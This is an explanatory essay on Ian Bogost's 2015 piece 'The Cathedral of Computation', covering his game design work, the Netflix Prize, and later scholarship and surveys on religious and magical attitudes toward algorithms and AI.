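# Ian Bogost's "The Cathedral of Computation": the 2015 essay on treating algorithms as gods

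## Ian Bogost and the talk about algorithms in 2015

*The Cathedral of Computation* is an essay by Ian Bogost, a media scholar and video game designer, about the way people talk about computers. The Atlantic, an American magazine, published it on 15 January 2015 with the subtitle "We're not living in an algorithmic culture so much as a computational theocracy." Bogost argues that people have come to treat algorithms, the step-by-step procedures that computers carry out, the way believers treat God, as a single unseen power that runs things. He says they overlook the machines, workers, companies and laws behind the results they credit to the algorithm.

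### A maker of models

Bogost earned a doctorate in comparative literature in 2004 and then spent almost twenty years at the Georgia Institute of Technology. When the essay appeared, he held a chair in media studies there and was a professor of interactive computing. He now teaches film and media studies and computer science at Washington University in St. Louis. He has written for The Atlantic since 2013 and has been chief designer at Persuasive Games, a small game studio, since 2003. Washington University's hiring announcement described him, fairly accurately, as both a critic and a practitioner, and his work as a practitioner matters for the essay.

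Bogost's best-known game began as a joke and grew beyond what he intended. In 2010 a researcher at New York University invited him to speak against "social games", as the Facebook games of the time were called. The biggest was FarmVille, which drew 110 million users within a year of its launch, according to Tyler (2015) in *Cows, Clicks, Ciphers, and Satire*. Bogost decided that a lecture would not be enough and built an example that would "act as its own theory". He describes the rules in his own account, *Cow Clicker*. Players get a cow and can click on it once every six hours, unless they pay to skip the wait.

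In *How a Cheeky Satire Became a Videogame Hit*, Jason Tanz of Wired reported that Bogost's game Cow Clicker grew from 5,000 players soon after launch to 50,000 by early September, and that some of them did not seem to be in on the joke. Bogost kept adding features, with what he called "compulsion and self-loathing". In 2011 he tried to end the game with a countdown clock, inviting players to "supplicate to the bovine gods" for more time by paying. When the clock ran out on 7 September 2011, every cow vanished, but some players kept clicking the empty spot. Bogost had therefore already run a mock religion around a computer game by the time he wrote about computers as idols.

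The scholarly side of this work is a theory of how designers make claims through games. In a short piece for a game-design textbook, *Persuasive Games*, Bogost starts from what he calls a source system, some part of the world such as traffic or football. The designer writes rules that imitate the aspects of it they find interesting. One person's football game is about coaching, and another's is about playing on the defensive line. One city simulator favours public services, and another favours suburban planning in the style of Robert Moses, the official who drove highways through and around New York. No version is neutral, because each designer already has a view of what a city is. Players bring their own view, notice where the game's rules depart from it, and have to think about the difference. Bogost calls this kind of persuasion procedural rhetoric, which means making an argument with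 rules that people act out instead of with words.

In Bogost's game *Airport Insecurity* (2005), the player queues for a security check at one of 138 American airports, with waiting times modelled on real data. The game sometimes puts a knife or a gun in the player's luggage, which the player can throw away or try to carry through. Bogost complained that the public could not find out how well the checks worked, and the player faces the same uncertainty at the scanner.

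A more ordinary example, from the book chapter *Procedural Rhetoric*, comes closer to the 2015 essay. You buy a DVD player, leave it in its box, and find out after the fourteen-day return period that it is broken. In a shop you can plead with the clerk, who may give way. Online, a program compares two dates and rejects the request. Bogost focuses on the company that settled for this crude rule, rather than blaming the computer for being rigid, as most people would. The clerk who gives way is also following a rule, such as "keep regular customers happy", and a programmer could have written that rule into the website. Somebody chose not to, perhaps because the budget was small or the firm bought its software off the shelf.

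Bogost builds simplified models himself, and he objects to other people's only when they pass for the thing itself. His kind of game only works if players know they are looking at a model. Someone playing SimCity, the city-building game, can see that it leaves out most of a city, but a page of search results gives little sign that anybody chose the rules behind it. In *The Cathedral of Computation*, Bogost wrote that games "willingly admit that they are caricatures" and that most other software does not. His own record complicates this contrast a little, since some players of his game Cow Clicker apparently didn't realize it was a caricature.

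### From a procedure to a company

An algorithm, in the textbook sense, is a finite list of steps for calculating something. William Uricchio, a media scholar, traces the idea back at least to Euclid's *Elements*, which contains a procedure for finding the largest number that divides two others. For 48 and 18, dividing 48 by 18 leaves a remainder of 12, dividing 18 by 12 leaves 6, and dividing 12 by 6 leaves nothing, so the answer is 6. Any person or machine that follows the steps gets the same answer.

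The algorithms people argued about in 2015 were less tidy, but a small example can still show how one works. Collaborative filtering predicts what a person will like from the ratings of people with similar tastes. Suppose three viewers have rated some films from one to five, and Ana has not yet seen *Up*.

| Viewer | *Alien* | *Casablanca* | *Jaws* | *Up* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 2 | 4 | ? |
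| Ben | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Carla | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Start by measuring how far Ana's taste lies from each of the others. She and Ben differ by one point on every film they share, so their average gap is 1. She and Carla differ by 4, 3 and 2 points, an average gap of 3. Now let each person's opinion count for one divided by the gap: Ben's counts for 1 and Carla's for ⅓. The prediction is the weighted average of their two ratings for *Up*:

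(1 × 4 + ⅓ × 2) ÷ (1 + ⅓) = 3.5

Ana will probably quite like it. The calculation uses no facts about the films at all, neither plot nor director nor genre. It also depends on a choice that the numbers do not settle. If the programmer listens only to Ana's nearest neighbour, the prediction is 4. If the programmer squares the gaps before dividing, so that distant tastes count for even less, it is 3.8. These are all reasonable procedures, and a person has to pick one. (Netflix once offered a million dollars for a better way of doing this, and Bogost's essay makes use of what happened next.)

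Even a finished procedure is only part of a program. The computer scientist Niklaus Wirth made this point in the title of his 1975 book, *Algorithms + Data Structures = Programs*. In *Algorithms and their others*, Dourish starts from that title to ask what people miss when they look only at algorithms. In the example above, the table is the data structure. Somebody also has to license *Up*, keep the servers running, and persuade Ana to rate films.

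In ordinary speech, though, "the algorithm" had come to mean all of that. Tarleton Gillespie, who studies media and technology, sorted out the word's uses in a draft that the scholarly blog Culture Digitally posted in June 2014, before Bogost's essay appeared. *Keyword*, Culture Digitally's later summary of Gillespie's finished essay, lists several. Programmers use the word for a trick of the trade. The public uses it as a synecdoche, a part that stands for the whole, so that "Google's algorithm" means the entire search service and the people with a stake in it. Companies use it as a talisman, because a complaint about "Facebook's algorithm" shifts some of the blame off Facebook. The published version, *Keyword: Algorithm* (2016), adds that software engineers often mean something quite simple where the broader public means something "unattainably complex".

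Google's origins also contributed to the stretching of the word "algorithm." The company did start with a particular algorithm, PageRank, which ranks a web page by the links that lead to it. A 2012 blog post, *Google's Algorithmic Ideology*, traces the company's success directly to PageRank and calls algorithms the essence of its worldview. When a company grows out of one clever algorithm, people can easily keep using the word for whatever the company becomes.

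### What people were saying

Bogost opened with four examples of how people talked about algorithms. A journalist in Slate reported that Google had announced a change to its algorithm. Kevin Slavin said in a TED talk that "we live in a world run by algorithms". The Guardian ran a piece in 2013 on how algorithms rule the world, and the website io9 listed ten that "dominate" it. These examples don't show how common such talk was, but other writers noticed the same tone. Uricchio described a surge of headlines that used the word, "often apocalyptically", and the blog post *Resisting the Habits of the Algorithmic Mind* quotes a scholar who had named 2015 "the year we get creeped out by algorithms".

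Ted Striphas, a communication scholar, had been blogging about "algorithmic culture", the phrase in Bogost's subtitle, since around 2010, and he meant something specific by it. People have always sorted, classified and ranked other people, places, objects and ideas, which Striphas counts as the work of culture. Over roughly thirty years, they had handed more and more of that work to computers. *Algorithmic culture* (Striphas, 2015), published five months after Bogost's essay, credits the phrase to Alexander Galloway, who used it in 2006. Striphas worries that culture stops being public when decisions about what counts as important move into systems that look democratic but may work like a new elite.

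Striphas's paper opens with an incident at Amazon. Over Easter 2009, more than 57,000 books, many of them with gay and lesbian themes, disappeared from the company's sales rankings and searches. Angry customers suspected a policy. Amazon blamed a cataloguing error, and according to press reports a technician in France had switched one database entry, "adult", from false to true, after which the change spread through the company's catalogues worldwide. Striphas's leading example of algorithmic culture therefore involves a technician, a database and a corporate press office rather than a mysterious formula, which is a reason to be careful about reading Bogost's subtitle as a refutation of Striphas.

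Striphas had used religious language before Bogost, suggesting in a blog post tagged "cultural authority" that the wish to hand cultural decisions to computers grew partly out of a "crisis of faith" around the Second World War, when people stopped trusting human beings to govern themselves decently. That hypothesis concerns why people delegate these decisions, whereas Bogost criticizes how they talk after delegating them.

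The other scholar Bogost singled out was Lev Manovich, a theorist of digital media. Bogost objected to a sentence in *The Algorithms of Our Lives*, an article for The Chronicle of Higher Education, in which Manovich (2013) wrote that software is to the early twenty-first century what electricity and the combustion engine were to the early twentieth. Bogost thought the comparison gave too much importance to one technology. Manovich had been making the comparison for a decade. In *Software Takes Command*, Manovich (2013) quotes a 2003 book proposal in which he and Benjamin Bratton wrote that electricity and the engine made industrial society possible and that software "similarly enables global information society".

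In context, the line is a plea to fellow academics. Manovich recalls visiting a good bookshop in Cologne in 2002 and finding hundreds of books on new media but none about software. People used software to write, edit films, design buildings and look at maps, but hardly anyone in the humanities studied it. The claim is also about software in general. Despite the article's title, algorithms come up mostly as a difficulty. Google was revising its search code up to 600 times a year, Manovich reports, and a single page on a large shopping site might involve dozens or hundreds of separate processes. Manovich then asks whether a one-page description of a system's algorithm could capture enough of what the system does. This doubt, which readers would not guess from the sentence about electricity alone, is close to the one Bogost raised a little over a year later.

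### Google's faith in itself

Bogost had used the religious comparison before, but only about Google, in *What Is 'Evil' to Google?*, also published in The Atlantic, in October 2013. Google had just announced that it would attach users' names and likenesses to advertisements without asking them, and critics were again citing the company's motto, "Don't be evil", against it. Bogost argued that they had misread the motto, and that Google used "evil" to mean whatever got in the way of its own kind of computational progress.

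Bogost's best material came from Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Schmidt had told a radio interviewer about a meeting on an advertising product at which an engineer pounded the table and said "that's evil". The discussion stopped, and eventually so did the project. Schmidt had at first thought Google's motto, "Don't be evil", was a stupid rule, since there was no book about evil "except maybe, you know, the Bible or something". In a 2013 essay, Bogost contrasted the Bible with the engineer's outburst and concluded that at Google, engineers' judgment had replaced scripture as the authority on evil. He wrote that the company had a "devout faith" that it could settle questions of right and wrong by engineering. He found the same attitude in programmers' slang. Wiktionary, the volunteer-written dictionary, gives the example "global variables are evil", where "evil" means bad practice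 that causes the programmer trouble later.

In 2013 Bogost cast only the people inside one company as believers, but by 2015 he had extended the charge to journalists, scholars and customers. The earlier case is narrower and easier to check, though it isn't strong either. It rests on a few remarks by executives and a dictionary entry, and Bogost himself says that Google never defined the word. Schmidt's story also allows a kinder reading, in which an employee objected to a product on moral grounds and the company listened. Schmidt never said what the product was, so we can't tell whether the engineer was protecting Google's users or its code.

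## The essay's argument and the cases behind it

Bogost starts with a test of how people talk about algorithms. The next time you hear someone mention them, he suggests in *The Cathedral of Computation*, "replace the term with 'God' and ask yourself if the meaning changes." He expects that it usually won't. He therefore thinks that what people call an algorithmic culture is a "devotional" one, in which computers have replaced gods in the minds of people who also believe that science has freed them from religion. Enlightenment thinkers set reason against faith, but he thinks people now take science itself on faith, and he sees this in the glut of books that promise "The Science of" anything from laughter to marijuana.

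Copies of the essay differ on whether Bogost includes himself among those who treat computers as gods. In The Hedgehog Review's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code*, Michael Sacasas quoted him on the computers "we have allowed to replace gods in our minds". Later copies have "people" and "their minds", as does Elezea's *Algorithms aren't gods* (2015), a blog post from the same month as the essay. In the ending, one version has "We don't want an algorithmic culture" and the other has "I don't want" one. It isn't clear who made the changes or why. The "we have allowed" wording suits the argument better, since a software designer could easily share the habit Bogost describes.

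### Running the test

The four examples that open *The Cathedral of Computation* are a reasonable place to try it. The last column substitutes "the market" for comparison.

| Original | With "God" | With "the market" |
|---|---|---|
| Google announced a change to its algorithm | Google announced a change to its God | Google announced a change to its market |
| We live in a world run by algorithms | We live in a world run by God | We live in a world run by the market |
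| Algorithms rule the world | God rules the world | The market rules the world |
| The 10 algorithms that dominate our world | The 10 Gods that dominate our world | The 10 markets that dominate our world |

Replacing "algorithm" with "God" fails in Bogost's own first example. In the original sentence, Google has an algorithm and changed it. The new version sounds absurd because God has no such owner and nobody announces a change to God. The fourth sentence becomes a ranking of gods, which is odd at best.

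The middle two sentences do pass the test, but they would pass just as well with "the market" or "lawyers". A defender of Bogost could answer that people worship the market too, but that is hard to say of lawyers. Both sentences say that something rules without naming a particular person or organization, so the test seems to detect writing that doesn't say who is doing what. That is worth detecting, and Bogost needs it for his later point about responsibility, but it isn't evidence of devotion. To find that, you would have to watch whether people trust and obey computers more than they should.

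Other scholars had already raised the underlying question without the religious metaphor. Barocas, Hood and Ziewitz (2013) asked in *Governing Algorithms* what exactly algorithms "do", and questioned the idea that "the algorithm" is one coherent thing to study.

### Clockwork, code and brains

*The Cathedral of Computation* argues that people talk this way because they have long explained the present by its newest machine. Bogost borrows an example from the technology writer Nicholas Carr, who noted in a 2008 Atlantic cover story that people thought of their brains as working "like clockwork" once they had mechanical clocks, and "like computers" once they had software. Bogost adds the metaphor of the organization as machine, which he takes from Gareth Morgan's book *Images of Organization*. That idea underlies Taylorism, the practice of timing and standardizing each movement a worker makes.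 He puts Manovich's comparison of software with electricity and the engine on the same list, and doubts that even those two were "paramount and exceptional" in their day. He says each generation believes it has reached the end of the chain of metaphors, but new machines keep extending it.

That history is a good reason to be wary of claims that everything is an algorithm. But it doesn't show that explanations modeled on machines are necessarily wrong, since the explanation of the heart as a pump has lasted.

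Bogost then criticizes Carr, who warns readers that such comparisons are temporary but goes on to say that the changes "go much deeper than metaphor", because the brain is plastic and adapts to new tools biologically. To Bogost this is the same mistake again, with neuroscience in place of software. He is about half right. Carr does treat brain science as the final word, which is the habit Carr had just described. But Bogost shows only that Carr's claim is fashionable, which doesn't make it false. Experiments can settle whether brains change physically with use, though they could never have settled whether brains are "like clockwork".

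Bogost is less fair to Larry Lessig, a legal scholar who argued that software controls people much as law does. He says the argument depends on an "accidental homophony", because programmers and lawyers both call their texts "code". But it would still hold in a language with separate words for the two. Lessig's argument requires little more than Bogost's own example, in which the shop's program leaves the buyer of a broken DVD player stuck.

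Bogost is harshest in this part about artificial intelligence. He thinks software and neuroscience support each other through the idea that computing describes or mimics the brain. Belief in "computing-as-thought" then "reaches the rank of religious fervor" when people think they can simulate cognition and achieve the singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes very fast. This combines two separate beliefs, since someone can think a computer could do what a brain does without expecting a sudden transformation of the world. Bogost calls the pair fervour without arguing against either belief.

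### Ducks, guards and satellites

The second half of the essay moves from words to things, beginning with the toys that people buy at Walmart. Bogost argues that manufacturing "isn't as machinic nor as automated as we think it is", in a passage that The Hedgehog Review quotes, even though the toys come sealed in plastic as if silent machines had stamped them out. A rubber duck requires vinyl, injection moulding, manual labour by Chinese workers, diesel for the ships and trucks, and steel for the containers.

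He thinks people picture the algorithm in the same false way, as a "flawless little trifle of lithe computer code" that they could hold in their palm. In *The Cathedral of Computation* he contrasts this picture with Google Search, a "monstrosity" that needs electricity, data centres, air conditioners, security guards and financial markets. Google Maps needs location satellites, cars with cameras on the roof and people to drive them, and it has to comply with the privacy laws of many countries. He concludes, "That's not algorithmic culture, it's just, well, culture."

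All of this is true, and people who say "the algorithm" do tend to forget the driver. But the lists don't separate what keeps a service running from what determines its results. A guard and a ranking formula both help keep Google Search running, and only the formula affects which of two pages comes first. A long list can show that an algorithm never works alone, but not how much it contributes. To find that out, you'd have to change only the algorithm and see what happens.

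Bogost anticipated the complaint that he underrates computation. "I don't want to downplay the role of computation in contemporary culture," he writes, and near the end he allows that algorithms influence the world, "sometimes profoundly". At least one early reader missed this. Afflictor's blog post *Algorithms Are Simplifications, Or Distortions* called the essay a "screed" which holds that algorithms are "not efficacious at all", and added that the distinction would matter little to anyone whose job they eliminate. The post misreads Bogost, but he invites the misreading by saying in the same passage that it's "not quite right" to call Netflix's recommendations or Google Maps "algorithmic", and that the simple, uninteresting truth is that the world has a lot of stuff in it.

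### What Netflix did with the prize

Only one of the cases, Netflix's contest to predict film ratings, has a published score. In October 2006 Netflix, which then mostly rented DVDs by post, released about 100 million ratings that some 480,000 customers had given to 17,770 films. It offered a million dollars to whoever could predict withheld ratings 10 percent more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. Bogost writes that Netflix closed the contest in 2009, that the method "didn't really improve Netflix's performance very much", and that the company ended up playing down ratings in favour of very specific genres, which it calls "altgenres".

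Netflix scored the entries by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and real ratings. Squaring gives large misses more weight. Two predictions that are each off by one star have an error of 1, while a perfect prediction and one that is off by two stars have an error of about 1.41, although the average miss is the same.

Most of the figures here come from *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012). The information about the 2007 blend comes from a Netflix engineer's account.

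| Method | Error, in stars |
|---|---|
| Guessing each film's average rating | 1.0540 |
| Cinematch, Netflix's own system | 0.9525 |
| Blend of two methods from the 2007 leaders | 0.88 |
| Target for the prize | 0.8572 |
| Winning entry, July 2009 | 0.8567 |

Netflix used two batches of withheld ratings, but Cinematch's error differed by only about 0.001 between them, so the rows are close enough to compare. After almost three years, the winning team, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, had reduced Cinematch's error by 10.06 percent, or less than a tenth of a star. A rival team matched the winning error of 0.8567 but lost because it submitted its entry twenty minutes later.

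The winning entry also blended hundreds of separate models, so it was far from a small, elegant piece of code. Its seven makers came from three competing teams and, according to Netflix, which announced the award in September 2009, had never all been in one room until the ceremony. Bogost could have made more of this, since it supports his argument better than anything he says about the prize.

The fate of the methods is more awkward for Bogost's argument. *Big & Personal*, a 2013 paper by the engineer Xavier Amatriain, reports that the leading team won an interim prize in 2007 with a mixture of 107 algorithms, after more than 2,000 hours of work. Netflix's engineers picked out the two that worked best. One was a simple kind of neural network. The other, matrix factorization, gives every viewer and every film a short list of numbers. A film's first number might turn out to track how violent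 it is, and a viewer's first number how much they like violence, although nobody assigns the numbers these meanings. The program multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results to predict a rating, and it adjusts the numbers until its predictions come close to the ratings it already has.

Together the two methods reduced the error to 0.88, achieving roughly three quarters of the improvement that the prize required. The engineers still had to adapt them to handle more than five billion ratings instead of 100 million, and to include new ratings as customers added them. Netflix then put both methods into service and was still using them in 2013. It never deployed the full 2009 winning entry. Engineers tested some of the newer methods in it and decided that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort".

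Bogost is right about the entry that won the million dollars, but he is misleading about the contest as a whole. Eleven months after his essay appeared, two Netflix executives wrote in *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) that the company still used algorithms from the competition to predict ratings.

His claim about the ratings is better supported. Once Netflix streamed films, it could see what people watched, when they watched it and which suggestions they ignored. Star ratings turned out to be a poor guide to what people watched. Todd Yellin, a Netflix executive, told Variety in 2017 that customers would give a documentary five stars and a silly film three, but watch the silly films more often. Netflix replaced stars with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down that year.

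The Netflix case goes wrong with the altgenres, which Bogost offers as the "something different" that the company turned to, such as "Emotional Hindi-Language Movies for Hopeless Romantics". The journalist Alexis Madrigal had worked out how Netflix made them and described the process in NHPR's *Netflix Built Its Microgenres By Staring Into The American Soul* (2014). Yellin hired aspiring screenwriters to watch films and score them for qualities such as romance, gore and how neatly the plot resolves. An algorithm then combined the tags into categories, depending largely on how many films would fit each one. Madrigal wrote a small program to copy the list, ran it for more than twenty hours, and counted 76,897 genres. The actor with the most categories was Raymond Burr, the star of the television series *Perry Mason*, and neither Madrigal nor Yellin could explain why.

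The screenwriters are the kind of hidden workers Bogost wants people to notice, but the genres also depend on algorithms. According to Amatriain, Netflix's software chooses which genres to show a customer, which films to put in each, and in what order. Two customers can see the same genre heading above completely different films. Netflix had moved from one set of algorithms to a larger set that used more human labour, but Bogost describes this as a move away from algorithms.

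Netflix also runs experiments that isolate the effect of its algorithms, which an inventory of parts can't do. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt write that the company randomly assigns customers to different versions of a recommendation algorithm, usually for two to six months, and compares how much they watch and how many cancel. The servers, film licences and office staff are the same for everyone, so a lasting difference between the groups comes from the algorithm. The company found several clear improvements every year, though most changes were too small to affect whether people kept their subscriptions. The two executives estimated that recommendations influenced about 80 percent of viewing hours, and that recommendations and personalization together saved more than a billion dollars a year. These estimates come from people describing their own product, and they include the effect of the taggers'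 work. Even so, they make it hard to see why "algorithmic" would be the wrong word for what Netflix does. The same executives also wrote that their system "is not one algorithm", a point Bogost had correctly made before them.

### Caricatures, gods and scripture

Bogost says that algorithms, rather than being gods, are caricatures, which keep some of a system's logic and drop the rest. SimCity is "a cartoon of urban planning", and he thinks people go wrong when they take Google or Facebook for more than caricatures.

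The Netflix Prize is a better example of caricature than SimCity, although Bogost doesn't use it that way. Netflix wanted to help people find something to watch, but success at that is hard to score, so it set contestants the simpler problem of predicting star ratings. Thousands of teams then spent years refining models of taste that left out the silly films. Amatriain concedes that the prize was a "proxy and simplified question". The word "caricature" doesn't fit every algorithm, however. Euclid's procedure for finding common divisors leaves nothing out and is never wrong. Bogost is describing models, the programs that stand in for people's tastes or for what a reader wants from a search, and those are the ones that worry people.

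Bogost ends by describing two errors. "The first error", as quoted in The Hedgehog Review, "turns computers into gods, the second treats their outputs as scripture." The first makes change look "pre-determined and inevitable", so nobody has to answer for it. Suppose a small newspaper loses half its readers after Google revises its rankings. If everyone accepts "the algorithm changed" as the explanation, nobody asks who at Google approved the change and what they expected it to do. The second error is to forget that a computer system offers one limited view of its subject. For example, a Netflix manager who trusted the predicted star ratings would have concluded that customers wanted more documentaries.

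A person can make one of these mistakes without the other. Plenty of people think that computers will take over no matter what anyone does, and also that search results are rubbish. A bank clerk may treat a credit score as the truth about a customer and have no opinion about the future of technology. The mistakes also have different remedies. Asking what the model leaves out helps with the second, and Bogost's talk of caricature is a good reminder to ask.

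His cure for the first is weaker. He wants people to see the whole tangle of machines, workers and laws instead of a single unseen power. But if a search result comes from data centres, guards, air conditioners and financial markets, blame is divided among so many things that nobody is held responsible, and the newspaper's editor is no better off than before. Some items on such a list do affect who is responsible. According to Feuerverger and colleagues, Netflix cancelled a planned second contest because it feared legal consequences after researchers showed that customers might be identifiable from supposedly anonymous ratings. The law prompted that decision, and somebody at Netflix made it. Bogost handled this better with the broken DVD player, where he focused on the company instead of listing everything involved.

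## Critics, scholars and studies of how people regard algorithms

### An older religion of technology

Michael Sacasas, then a doctoral student at the University of Central Florida, wrote a long and mostly friendly reply to *The Cathedral of Computation* on his personal blog, and The Hedgehog Review published an edited version. Sacasas agrees that people revere technology and that this stops them thinking clearly about it, but he disputes Bogost's account of history. He already called the fatalism Bogost criticizes the "Borg Complex", after the Star Trek villains who announce that resistance is futile.

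Bogost had written that reason and science were "beginning to flip into their opposites". This assumes that religion is their opposite, an idea Sacasas thinks Bogost took from the Enlightenment, whose thinkers saw religion as irrational and authoritarian. Sacasas prefers the account in *The Religion of Technology*, by the historian David Noble, who argued that technology and faith "are merged, and always have been", and insisted that he meant this literally. Noble traced the merger back about a thousand years, when monastic piety and mechanical invention combined with the expectation that the world would soon end, and followed it through Francis Bacon to atomic weapons, the space programme and artificial intelligence. In Sacasas's account, the Enlightenment kept Christian hopes but renamed them, with Providence becoming Progress, Heaven becoming Utopia, and Grace becoming Technology.

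Noble's chapter on AI has better evidence of devotion than Bogost's essay does. One researcher who built simulated life forms told an interviewer, "I am God to the universes I create." Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, taught courses at MIT and Stanford on "saving the world", and hoped for a "global algorithm" that would bring peace and harmony. Fredkin was looking to an algorithm for salvation, which goes further than writing a headline that says algorithms rule the world. But Noble's believers are mostly people who build the technology, and Bogost was also accusing journalists, scholars and customers, and customers probably don't hope to gain immortality by using services such as Google Maps.

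We also can't infer what people believe now from a religious origin. Monks founded hospitals, and a surgeon can work in one today without sharing their faith. Sacasas adds that huge projects need huge motives, perhaps something like religious devotion, but his example is the moon landing, which he attributes to the Cold War.

If Noble is right, Bogost can't describe the worship of computers as a recent lapse from the Enlightenment. His advice to treat computation "scientifically or culturally" instead of theologically also offers less of an escape, because on Noble's account religious hopes run through science too. Bogost's warnings about the two errors still hold, since a manager who takes a predicted film rating for the truth is wrong however old the habit is. Sacasas strengthens the point about responsibility by remarking, in the blog version, that the religion of technology seems to have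 no doctrine of final judgment. The comparison with God is therefore slightly odd, because Christians expect to answer for what they do and Bogost complains that people talk about algorithms so that nobody is held responsible.

Brower (2020), in *Genealogy of Algorithms*, looks for religion in the mathematics itself. Thomas Bayes, whose theorem underlies much statistical prediction, also wrote a treatise on God's benevolence, in which the happiest universe contains beings of every rank. Brower sees in this an early sketch of the ranked-choice ballot, and suggests that religiosity "likely remains encoded" in algorithms. I don't think the history is enough to support this, because Bayes's theorem gives the same answer from the same inputs whatever the user's religious beliefs.

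The blog Afflictor misread Bogost, but its remark about people who lose their jobs to software deserves an answer. If a firm replaces its invoice clerks with a program, the clerks might benefit from learning which manager decided to buy the program, because a union can bargain with a manager.

### Cathedrals and black boxes

Ed Finn, who directs the Center for Science and the Imagination at Arizona State University, made the most direct scholarly use of the essay. The opening pages of his book *What Algorithms Want* (2017) discuss Bogost's cathedral, and a later part discusses Bogost's game Cow Clicker. In an Italian text of those opening pages on Doppiozero, Finn calls the cathedral a useful metaphor and adds that when something goes wrong and an awkward fact shows through, people's instinct is to ignore it and keep their faith. Reader (2020), in *Review of 'What Algorithms Want'*, reports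 that Finn also takes up Bogost's point about the labour and materials behind an algorithm, and adds that ideological choices lie behind it too.

Finn explains the origin of this faith differently. In a 2017 interview with ASU News, *What do algorithms really want?*, he goes back to Leibniz, the philosopher who imagined a universal language that would describe the laws of nature perfectly. Computers come out of mathematics, Finn says, "and so we want to believe" that they share its perfection. This explanation fits ordinary users better than Noble's because it doesn't depend on monks or a hope of immortality.

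Finn disagrees with Bogost about what algorithms do to people. *Algorithms Are Redrawing the Space for Cultural Imagination* describes people who change how they speak so that a machine will understand them, or plan a weekend around the selfies they could take. They can do this without revering anything. If enough people do it, "algorithmic culture" describes something real in their behaviour, which Bogost was reluctant to grant. Finn is less convincing when he says that Google has changed how we remember, and invites anyone over thirty to count the phone numbers they still know. People stopped learning phone numbers because their phones store them, which has little to do with search engines. He also appeals to the plasticity of the brain, an argument Bogost criticized when Nicholas Carr made it.

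Other scholars made similar complaints in different terms. *Deconstructing the algorithmic sublime* (Ames, 2018) introduced a group of articles meant to dispel the "sublime" feeling algorithms inspire, the sense of facing something too vast to grasp. Ames includes technologists among the people who only partly understand algorithms. This matters for Bogost's argument because people who see a system as an unreadable black box may also conclude that nobody can regulate it.

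Schradle's *In Algorithms We Trust* (2020) uses the word "magic" and doesn't cite Bogost. It relies on the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's distinction between religion, which treats nature as if it were human, and magic, which treats human actions as if they were part of nature's machinery. Schradle finds this kind of magical thinking in people who expect to use computing to upload minds and abolish death.

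The article then compares machine learning with quantum computing and says both kinds of system "must necessarily" be black boxes. That is true only of quantum computers, because measuring one partway through disturbs the calculation. Engineers can stop a neural network at any step and read every number in it without affecting the result. They often can't say what the numbers mean, but research can narrow that gap in their knowledge.

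Schradle's medical example is more useful. Deep Patient, a program developed at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, predicted illnesses from liver cancer to schizophrenia better than earlier methods, but nobody was certain which patterns it had learned to recognize. A doctor might sensibly rely on such a program because of its good record, or unwisely because its workings seem mysterious, and an observer could not tell which.

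### Blessed by the algorithm

Bogost inferred reverence from the way people talk, and the phrase "blessed by the algorithm" is openly religious. It easily passes his substitution exercise. For *Blessed by the algorithm*, Singler (2020) searched Twitter for the phrase and found 181 tweets posted between September 2014 and October 2019, which she sorted by hand into seven overlapping types. The largest group, with 54 tweets, made general statements such as "Today, I have been blessed by the algorithm." Another 33 were about gig work, 31 about how well somebody's posts or videos had done, and 19 about good recommendations. Only 26 of the 181, counting overlaps, contained further religious elements such as altars or prayers.

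Many of the tweets followed one from March 2018, in which a Twitter executive, Keith Coleman, repeated what a driver for the ride-hailing company Lyft had told him: "Today has been great. I've been blessed by the algorithm." Lyft's software assigns the rides that drivers depend on for income, and drivers can't see how it chooses. "Blessed" is a good word for receiving something you need from a source you can't inspect, whether or not you worship it.

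The earliest tweet is more awkward for Bogost, who argues that the language of worship hides who is paying. It appeared four months before his essay and made fun of the Facebook page of Trident, a chewing gum brand. The writer used that language and still knew who was paying: "Because Trident has money," the company's updates would be "blessed by the Algorithm".

Singler accepts that many of the tweets are jokes and doesn't treat them as professions of faith, but argues that jokes can still shape belief. Singler's earlier research on Jediism, a religion that grew out of the *Star Wars* films, gives this argument some support. Evolvi (2023), in *Comment by Evolvi to Singler*, reads the article as evidence against the theory that modern life has lost its sense of enchantment. But 181 tweets in five years are limited evidence against such a broad theory. Because they were found by searching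 for a religious phrase, they also can't show how common religious language is.

Some people use religious language about technology literally. Schradle describes Way of the Future, a church that the engineer Anthony Levandowski registered with the American tax authorities for the worship of a godhead based on AI. Singler describes the Turing Church, whose members hope to build gods and use technology to raise the dead. One of its founders, Giulio Prisco, complains that most other transhumanists recoil from anything that sounds like religion.

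### Who finds AI magical

Researchers can ask people about awe directly in surveys. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) ran seven studies and mostly found that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it. Most people expect the opposite. All 36 executives they asked at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

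In one study by Tully and colleagues, 1,006 Americans took a 25-question test about AI. They then rated statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry" from 1 to 7, and said whether they would prefer a person or an AI for jobs like inventing a recipe or a funny story. For each extra question people got right, their rating of AI as magical was 0.09 points lower on average, and their preference for AI was 0.10 points lower. Tully and colleagues estimated that the sense of magic accounted for between 0.01 and 0.03 of that 0.10, so most of the difference in preference had some other source.

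A further study gave 1,000 people a test of 17 questions and asked about more feelings.

| Rating, from 1 to 7 | Average change per extra right answer |
|---|---|
| AI seems magical | −0.13 |
| AI inspires awe | −0.14 |
| Fear of what AI will do to humanity | −0.09 |
| AI is capable of various tasks | +0.07 |
| Readiness to adopt AI | −0.04 |

People who knew less about AI felt both more awe and more fear. In 1917 Rudolf Otto described the experience of God as a similar mix of terror and fascination, and Singler notes that the scholar Robert Geraci has applied Otto's description to AI. But people who knew less also thought AI was less capable, which is hard to reconcile with the second error Bogost describes, treating a computer's output as scripture.

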